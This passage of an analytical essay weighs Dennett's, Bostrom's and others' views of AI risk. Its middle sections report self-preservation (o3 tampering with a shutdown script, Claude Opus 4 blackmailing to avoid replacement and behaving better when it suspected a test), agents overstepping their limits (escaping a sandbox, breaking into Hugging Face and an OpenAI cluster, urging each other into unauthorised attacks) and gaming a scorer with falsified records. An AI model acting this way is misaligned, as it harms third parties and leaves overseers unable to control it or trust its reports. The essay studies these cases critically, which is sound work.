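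That would be reassuring about skills people already have. But Dennett worried about a system that fails without warning, and right after such a failure a doctor would be in the position of the Polish doctors, not the Norwegian ones. Neither study covers doctors who train with the software from their first day, since even the least experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

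### Do people follow bad advice?

Researchers study over-reliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in Germany showed 27 radiologists a series of mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80 per cent of the time when the rating was right, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

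A small Pakistani trial in 2025 tested whether training would help. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to check its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted mistakes in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent, against 85 per cent for the others. Many of them followed the bad advice despite their training.

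The experiments exaggerate the danger by including so many errors. Dratsch's system was wrong in 12 of the 40 main cases, and the advice in the Pakistani experiment was wrong in half the cases. A busy doctor is sensible to usually follow a system that is rarely wrong, but she will look gullible in any experiment that plants an error in every second or third case. Neither experiment involved real patients or showed that patients would be better off without the machine. They do show that people find it hard to tell good advice from bad when both come from the same source, which is the part of Dennett's argument that his example of the doctor did not establish.

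### Tests in which models resist shutdown

Evidence for the danger Bostrom described, that machines will take control, has to come from how the machines behave. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that studies dangerous abilities in AI, gave language models easy maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's model o3 tampered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When its instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still tampered with the program in 7 of 100.

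Two researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test and blamed the instructions, which told the model both to finish the problems and to let itself be switched off. When they told the model that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the tampering stopped. Palisade later tested more models and reported that several sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the instructions clearly ruled it out.

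Bostrom's theory does not require a machine to want to survive. Some critics answered that o3 had no such wish and was only trying to finish its maths, but a model that blocks a shutdown to finish a worksheet is a very simple case of what the theory predicts. The DeepMind result is a better objection, because it suggests that a clear instruction may be enough to fix the problem. If so, resistance to shutdown is an ordinary fault that engineers can correct, at least in models that follow instructions.

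Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a more dramatic test the same year. It gave models control of a fictional company's email, where they could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had deliberately written the scenario so that blackmail was almost the only way to avoid replacement, so that figure is a poor guide to how often a model would do this at work. In a separate set of runs, the model made the threat 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation was real, but less than 7 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

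Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute compared this kind of work to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when enthusiastic scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls. That is a fair criticism of the blackmail story. It applies less well to the shutdown tests, where other researchers changed one sentence and measured the effect. The last pair of figures points to a problem with every test, since tests are less informative when a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested.

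### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into real systems while OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym. In this benchmark, an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden item of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had fewer safeguards than the company's public products, and that an unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity.

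OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other, but they bypassed both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, running their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. Over the following week, agents also took over a research cluster inside OpenAI.

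OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team's repair happened to erase the message board, but the people in charge did not know what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board. No alarm led to an investigation until 19 July.

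Other laboratories had similar trouble. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests.

### What the agents were after

The agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. OpenAI's main explanation is that they were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR's investigators thought the agents were trying more to learn how the automatic scorer worked than to find the answers. Many had already worked out the flag by cheating, but some had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the company wrote that the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

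Some of the tasks were also impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among these. The agents rarely gave up. The longer they worked on a hopeless problem, the further some of them strayed from what their instructions allowed.

Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the models had no malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. But one agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then noted that it might still lead to a solution. Another hesitated over harming a real company, until a third agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. METR concludes that they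 recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but took part because the results would be useful to many agents and because they tended to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained false records of what an agent had done. Wherever the investigators found a written reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not a person.

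METR's conclusions about motive depend heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may not fully explain why they acted as they did. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They could not run new experiments on the main model. The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced the behaviour.

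OpenAI examined the training and found that agents had probed systems they were not supposed to touch more and more often during a run that contributed to the model. The training had rewarded some of this probing. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) notes that some agents also cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Which picture does the break-in fit?

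The break-in fits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis well. No one at OpenAI had asked the agents to collect passwords or take control of servers, and their original goal was as trivial as a mark on a test. Yet according to OpenAI, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This also counts against Dennett's hope that a tool without dangerous motives will not behave as if it had them.

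The treacherous turn fits much less well, because these agents did not wait until they were strong enough to win. They misbehaved for two months, left records of it all over OpenAI's systems and got in each other's way. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of METR's investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". On Bostrom's account, there might have been no warning shot. Agar had expected early machines to give themselves away through clumsy plans, and these agents did, although he also expected their programmers to notice in time.

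Parts of the story support Dennett. In 2019 he said that if people let AI systems evolve and learn instead of installing their goals by hand, "We will not be in control". The agents could find security holes that no human had reported, yet hundreds of them worked for days to satisfy a check that did not exist. They were highly competent but misunderstood something basic, which fits Dennett's fear of giving machines more autonomy than they can handle.

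But Dennett expected people to overestimate machines, whereas OpenAI's staff underestimated how able and persistent the agents were. They believed that the barriers would hold. Nobody there asked the agents for a judgement and trusted it too far. Dennett's proposed remedies, such as listing a product's known shortcomings, would not have helped, because the agents' strengths caused the trouble. The case is closer to Wiener's example of an operator who learns too late what his machine is doing.

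The agents also got some of their goals from each other. Bownds (2019), in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, quotes the philosopher Andy Clark as saying that Dennett and Chalmers had mainly discussed "passive AI minds", which pursue an objective that people impose on them. Chalmers had argued that designers must therefore choose the objective with great care. That advice does not cover an agent that starts with one task and picks up another from a message board.

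People gave the agents computers, a great deal of time, weak safeguards and a reward for passing, and the agents then took access that nobody had given them. The harm required both a badly sealed system and agents that kept going when a task proved impossible. The break-in is evidence that machines can exceed their authority without anyone telling them to. It is much weaker evidence that they would try to keep control, since these agents were trying to get a pass mark.

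### Losing control without a takeover

Dennett explained how people might give up control to machines, but not why they could never get it back. Bostrom described a permanent loss of control, but his account depended on a machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently through steps that each make sense, even if no machine seeks power and AI abilities do not leap suddenly.

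They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, and ask why. Part of their answer is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The larger part is that the systems cannot run without people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people she has never met grew, shipped and brewed it for money, and she can pay because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy.

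If machines can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the economy no longer needs most people as workers or, once they lose their wages, as customers. Similarly, a state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has good reasons to educate them and listen to them, but it has fewer if it can fund itself by taxing AI companies. A harmful ideology that destroys its own followers tends to die out with them, but it could survive if machines were able to keep spreading it.

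Competition drives the process. Suppose that nine-tenths of an industry insists on human approval for every major decision and grows at 5 per cent a year, while the other tenth lets machines decide and grows at 10 per cent. After fifty years the automated firms have more than half the market, although no firm has changed its policy. In practice the shift would be faster, because the cautious firms would see what was happening and copy their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to replace it. A hospital that expects to automate diagnosis in ten years will train fewer diagnosticians now, which will leave it dependent on the machines.

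People might not notice the loss at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose they go from controlling a whole economy to controlling a fifth of one ten times as large. They can then buy twice as much of anything whose supply has also grown tenfold. But the supply of land has not grown, so if everyone spends the same share of their income on it, people will end up with a fifth of the land they had. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "relative disempowerment". It becomes "absolute" when people can no longer afford necessities such as food and energy, and could then end in human extinction.

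This danger differs from Dennett's because it doesn't require anyone to be deluded. A manager may know exactly what a machine can and cannot do and still hand over the decision, as Chalmers predicted, because a competitor already has. Making each machine obey its owner would not prevent it, since every owner in the story gets what he asked for.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that this story contains almost no human resistance and that every feedback in it makes the problem worse. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people may decide not to walk through. Jedlička expects the mere prospect of powerful AI to set off political movements and perhaps serious conflict before the machines arrive, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. He calls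 such an upheaval a "social singularity".

He is right that the future will not be a smooth extrapolation of present trends. The break-in led OpenAI to lock away the model responsible and delay some of its most advanced training, which is the kind of braking he has in mind. But resistance has to succeed to matter. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that people would object, and answer that companies enriched by AI could use their money to influence both the law and public opinion. Conflict may also speed up the transfer of control, since a country at war has the strongest reasons to take its soldiers out of the loop.

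A harder question for the theory is who ends up in control. If machines do all the work but a few thousand people own them, power has passed to those people, which is an older and different problem from machines taking control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the machines' work would be too fast, too large and too complicated for even the owners to supervise. METR's investigation gives this some support. Its three investigators had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that the AI was often unreliable, but they had no other way to get through the material in six days.

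### Telling the two pictures apart

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having many causes and no single defining event. That makes it hard for people living through it to recognise, but some observations would help distinguish it from a takeover.

The most direct test is to take a machine out of service and see what stands in the way. If people gave control away, the obstacles will be human, such as staff who have forgotten how to do the work or a firm that will lose money, and the machine will do nothing to stop its removal. If the machine took control, it will act to prevent its removal. A hospital or a bank could run this test as a drill every year. The drill would also measure deskilling better than any study so far, because it would test people on their first day without the system.

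Dennett and Chalmers give different explanations for why people might hand control to machines. In Dennett's, people overestimate the machines, and in Chalmers's, they are competing with rivals who have already handed over control. Researchers can test which explanation applies by telling users exactly how often a system is wrong and in what kinds of case. If users then rely on it less, they had been overestimating it. If they understand the figures and still hand over the decision because their rivals have, better information will not solve the problem, and only an agreement or a law that also binds the rivals is likely to.

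For agents like those at OpenAI, the useful experiments test what makes them stop. A developer could tell them that some tasks are impossible and give full marks for correctly reporting failure. If the unauthorised behaviour disappears, it came from persistence and a badly designed reward. It would be far more worrying if agents kept acquiring access their task no longer required. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether the behaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances.

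A treacherous turn would be the hardest to detect. Researchers can look for signs of one by comparing how agents behave when they have reason to think someone is watching with how they behave when they don't. The Hugging Face agents faked records to fool a scorer but apparently didn't try to disguise their written reasoning, which METR could read. If later agents behave well in every monitored run, developers will need other evidence, perhaps from inside the model, to tell whether the agents have improved or have learned what the monitors look for.

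## Does talk of superintelligence distract from present dangers?

Dennett thought that people who worried about superintelligence were spending their time on the wrong danger. A researcher who spends a year looking for signs of a treacherous turn can't spend that year finding out whether doctors are losing their skills. Dennett made this complaint several times between 2012 and 2024, but the danger he thought was being overlooked changed from dependence on the internet in 2012, to misplaced trust in clueless machines in 2015, to fake people at the end of his life.

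### The exchange of 2012

In *The mystery of David Chalmers*, written for the symposium on Chalmers's paper, Dennett (2012) praised the paper as fair and scholarly and compared its construction to an Agatha Christie plot, but he thought much less of its subject. In a passage that Goebel (2024) quotes in *Dualism (5)*, he called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime, in spite of its air of cautious foresight", because it deflected attention from a danger that had already arrived. People had become enslaved by the internet, he wrote, and hardly anyone had a plan for a crash. He asked how oil companies would get fuel to their distributors, how banks would make payments and how hospitals would update their records.

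Goebel answers that it would be very hard to bring down the whole internet, and that people depend just as much on the electricity grid. He also points out that automation can fail and still be safer than what it replaced. In 2009 a control system on the Washington Metro failed to detect a stationary train, and nine people died in the collision. But in 1910 an American railway superintendent claimed that one person was killed on the railways every hour, or almost 9,000 a year. This comparison is a good argument against going back to the old railways, but it doesn't answer Dennett's question of whether people could cope if the new system stopped.

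A partial test came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. There was no general panic, but the internet itself kept working, which made the repairs much easier.

Chalmers replied to Dennett and McDermott together, because McDermott had also named topics he thought more important, environmental catastrophe and nuclear war. Chalmers answered that a topic may still matter even if another matters more. He wanted a hundred or so people to study the singularity even if its chance was only 1 per cent, which would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions about the environment. He accepted that the hundred might achieve nothing, but argued that nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of the thinking.

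This reply assumes that the hundred people are hardly needed elsewhere. That is true if they are philosophers who would otherwise write about consciousness, but if they all come from a group of 2,000 network specialists, 5 per cent fewer specialists are left to work on network failures. Chalmers's assumption was safe in 2012, when few people were working on the singularity and most of them had never worked on anything like network failures. It becomes less safe as the subject grows, and it applies poorly to politicians. A parliamentary committee that spends eight of its ten days of AI hearings on superintelligence has two left for all other AI issues.

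Dennett's argument also holds only if people who stopped thinking about the singularity would turn to the weaknesses of the internet instead. They might not, and Dennett himself spent most of his ten pages on consciousness rather than on those weaknesses.

His phrase about an "air of cautious foresight" suggests another way the distraction might work. Someone who worries about a remote and exciting danger may feel she has already been prudent, and so worry less about a dull one. A good story would make this more likely. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an academic remarks that Bostrom and Tegmark have "wonderful stories", which makes their scenarios easy to talk about but does not mean the greatest risk lies there. If attention works like this, talk of superintelligence could do harm even when researchers and money are plentiful.

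### The extinction statement and its critics

By 2023 the argument had reached heads of government. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the issue very carefully, and in November he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

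Dennett signed it too. His name comes directly after Chalmers's on the list, and staff at the Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

Dennett's signature doesn't show that he had changed his mind about superintelligence, because the statement neither mentions it nor explains how AI might cause extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who also signed, later wrote on his blog that he had been thinking of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and had paid little attention to the word "extinction". Less than a year after signing, Dennett responded "Yawn!" in an interview to the idea that a conscious machine would take over the world and enslave everyone.

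In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, tried to head off the charge of distraction. He named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, and said that governments needed to confront the risk of extinction "as we grapple with" these. He was right that a society can deal with several risks at once, but he was also asking for extinction risk to be a global priority, and governments can't give priority to everything.

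Many critics thought that talk of superintelligence did distract from present dangers. In June 2023 Nature's editors told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. Other critics wanted people to focus on harm that AI systems were already causing, such as biased decisions about individuals and fake pornography.

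The companies' interests are a good reason to check what their executives claim, but not a good reason to reject it. Many university researchers also supported the claim. Warning that its own product might kill everyone would also be a strange way for a company to argue against regulation, although a large company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Huw Price, who had helped found the Cambridge centre for existential risk, wrote the most careful reply to the editorial. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management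 said it aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100.

Price suggests a much stricter standard for a danger to the whole species. There are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one for every 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a crude upper limit on the risk of extinction that people should accept from AI. Even at that level, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 deaths. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 18 per cent, more than a million times the limit. Their estimates may be far too high, but they would have to be too high by that factor before anyone could dismiss the subject by Price's standard.

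The principle counters Nature's claim that these risks don't merit serious discussion, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide its budget among several dangers that pass the test. Price accepts that time and money are limited. He recommends that the same community study immediate and long-term risks, since any regulator will have to deal with both and early decisions may restrict later ones. That is sensible, but the community would still have to make hard choices about how to divide its time and money.

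### Counterfeit people

Two weeks before the extinction statement, The Atlantic published an essay by Dennett about a different threat to civilisation, programs that pass for human beings online. He considered these counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", according to Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, which quotes the essay at length. He wanted governments to outlaw making them and passing them along.

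Dennett thought that these fakes would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned to expose them. To see why, suppose that one in every hundred video callers to a bank is a fake, and that the bank's software catches 95 per cent of fakes but wrongly flags 5 per cent of real people. Among 10,000 callers, it will flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine customers. If the bank hangs up on everyone flagged, it will turn away about five honest people for each fraud it stops.

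Dennett's larger fear was for democracy, which needs voters who know roughly what they are consenting to. He expected counterfeit people to play on voters' fears and talk them into policies that would leave them even easier to manipulate. Otherwise, he thought, people would stop paying attention altogether and become "passive and ignorant pawns".

Dennett modelled his remedy on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles on many banknotes that colour photocopiers detect and are built not to copy. He wanted AI companies to put a similar watermark into everything their systems produce, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that interrupts fakes with a warning. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties". Companies would be liable for any misuse of their products, and of the products of those products.

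He admitted that this system would not be foolproof. It works for money partly because few companies make photocopiers. Anyone with a good computer can run an openly released AI model and leave out the watermark. A missing watermark would then prove nothing, and people who had learned to rely on it might be easier to fool. Liability looks more promising, because it gives companies a reason to worry about misuse before they release a product.

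Some readers of Daily Nous thought the essay contradicted Dennett's own philosophy. They asked how he could call a chatbot a counterfeit person when he had been willing to credit even a chess computer with beliefs. Another reader correctly answered that Dennett never said every system with beliefs is a person. In his essay on HAL, he required much more than beliefs for responsibility. A counterfeit person may have a few real beliefs in Dennett's sense, but nobody can hold it responsible for what it says.

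In *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI*, an October 2023 interview with Tufts Now, Dennett called himself an alarmist and said he had been giving almost all his energy to the problem. He had also begun to worry about losing control of the machines. Software copies itself accurately but with occasional changes, so it can evolve. Darwin had observed that people domesticate a species by controlling its reproduction. Rats and bedbugs live alongside people without being domesticated, and Dennett thought undomesticated software had already arrived. In 2000, Joy had made much the same argument about machines that copy themselves.

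One of Dennett's examples was weaker than he thought. He said that GPT-4 had worked out that OpenAI was testing it, evaded control, and pretended to be visually impaired to trick someone into solving a CAPTCHA. The model did tell that lie, but it had not escaped control. Outside researchers had arranged the experiment, and a person carried out the model's actions on the web.

In *Daniel Dennett's last interview* (2024), published in The Spectator Australia the week after he died, Dennett told an interviewer on Zoom that she might be talking to a fake Dennett. Without new rules and laws, he said, people would lose the capacity for trust, "and that could be the end of civilisation". In early 2024, fraud of this kind led an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong to transfer about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes. But people can adapt, for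 example by ringing a colleague back on a number they already have. Dennett showed that counterfeit people could do great damage, but he offered little evidence that the damage would bring down a civilisation. He had criticised believers in the singularity for moving just as quickly from the possible to the alarming.

Dennett's last warning doesn't fit the division that critics drew in 2023 between present harms and extinction, because he thought a danger that already existed could end civilisation without any superintelligence. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, thought Dennett's warning had lost out to better-funded talk of extinction. If he was right, this would be an example of the distraction Dennett complained about, although Dennett had helped the warning about extinction by signing it.

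### An experiment on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether warnings of extinction make people worry less about nearer harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the first on 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third on 4,800 Americans in June.

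Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

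Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how great its impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

| Participants' rating | First study | Second study | Third study |
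|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28† | not reported | +0.25† |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18† | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people take extinction somewhat more seriously. If Dennett was right about the psychology, the other three rows should contain negative numbers, but there is only one, and it narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if none were true. The drop also did not reappear in the third study, which was larger. A rough margin of error, calculated from that study's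 published figures, makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. In the first study, the extinction headlines even increased concern about immediate harms. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiment as proof that the charge of distraction "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

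The experiment is good evidence against one version of the charge, that reading about extinction quickly makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. It can't show the effect of years of such headlines, or how funders divide their money. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a foundation with $10 million can't give the full amount to each. The public could go on worrying about bias while every new grant went to research on superintelligence. Legislators also have limited time, and they respond to lobbyists and party leaders as well as to public opinion.

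To test whether talk of superintelligence distracts from present dangers, a researcher could take foundations that began to fund work on extinction after 2014 and check whether their grants for work on present harms fell relative to those of similar foundations that did not. For legislation, she could look for bills on present harms that were dropped in favor of bills on advanced AI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both, since it regulates the use of AI in hiring and policing and also places duties on the makers of the most capable models. But we can't tell from this one law what lawmakers would have written if nobody had been talking about extinction.

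Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to mobilise the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have not produced lasting public pressure for regulation because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and see no connection between extinction and their own lives. From a message test with 1,063 respondents, they conclude that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more than warnings of extinction do. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they are studying which message persuades, not which danger is greatest. If they are right, even people who fear superintelligence above all might build more support for regulation by talking about unemployment.

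### The two sides since 2024

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, make the most extreme case about superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train AI systems without knowing how to choose what the systems will want. Their analogy is evolution, which shaped people to eat energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners with no energy. They expect a superintelligence to depart from its makers' intentions in similarly unpredictable ways and to kill everyone as a result, so they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one. Bostrom called disaster a plausible default in 2014, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider it practically certain with present methods. In their view, nearly every other problem with AI is minor by comparison.

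In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement, signed this one too, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The 2023 signatories had asked only that the danger be made a priority, which a politician could endorse without doing anything. A ban is a definite demand, but it would not address doctors' trust in faulty diagnostic systems or the creation of counterfeit people.

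The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factory owners had to learn how to reorganise their work around it. Like Dennett, they think of AI as a tool, and they expect people to keep control of it by fairly ordinary means, such as audits and monitoring. One of their examples is a program that American hospitals bought to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked the program, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it sometimes predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

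Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some measures against superintelligence would make other dangers worse, which is a better argument than distraction. If a government allows only a few companies to build advanced AI, a reckless project may be easier to stop. But those companies will gain a great deal of power, and a fault in one of their systems will affect far more people. This conflict would exist even if attention and money were unlimited, so Chalmers's reply of 2012 doesn't answer the argument.

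Other measures help with both present dangers and those feared from superintelligence. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was an ordinary security failure that harmed a real company, and also a case of machines exceeding their authority. Sealing test systems properly guards against both problems, as does a law requiring companies to report such incidents. The two sides can agree on these measures even if they disagree completely about superintelligence, but they can't agree on whether to ban its development.

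Bostrom has written more about what people could gain from superintelligence. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he supposes that everything goes well, and asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he asks when people should build a superintelligence if they consider only the interests of those already alive. He thinks building one is more like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette, since everyone alive will die of something, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing.

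Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a superintelligence would either give them 1,000 years or kill them at once. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 96 per cent, but waiting could still be better if safety research is reducing that chance. If the risk is now 20 per cent, a year's delay makes disaster less likely, but about 0.75 per cent of people will die during that year. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk falls by more than about half a percentage point a year. Bostrom concludes that in many cases people should develop the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully.

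Bostrom's answer depends heavily on whom he counts. Someone who also cares about people who might live later would accept a very long delay for a small reduction in the risk, and Bostrom's earlier work on existential risk encouraged readers to think this way. His answer also depends on a guess that a superintelligence would give people a thousand years of life. But his argument changes the dispute over distraction, because he treats the deaths happening now as a reason to build a superintelligence sooner. The critics of 2023 wanted those with power over AI to pay more attention to people who are suffering today. Bostrom does pay attention to them, but most of those critics would reject his conclusion.
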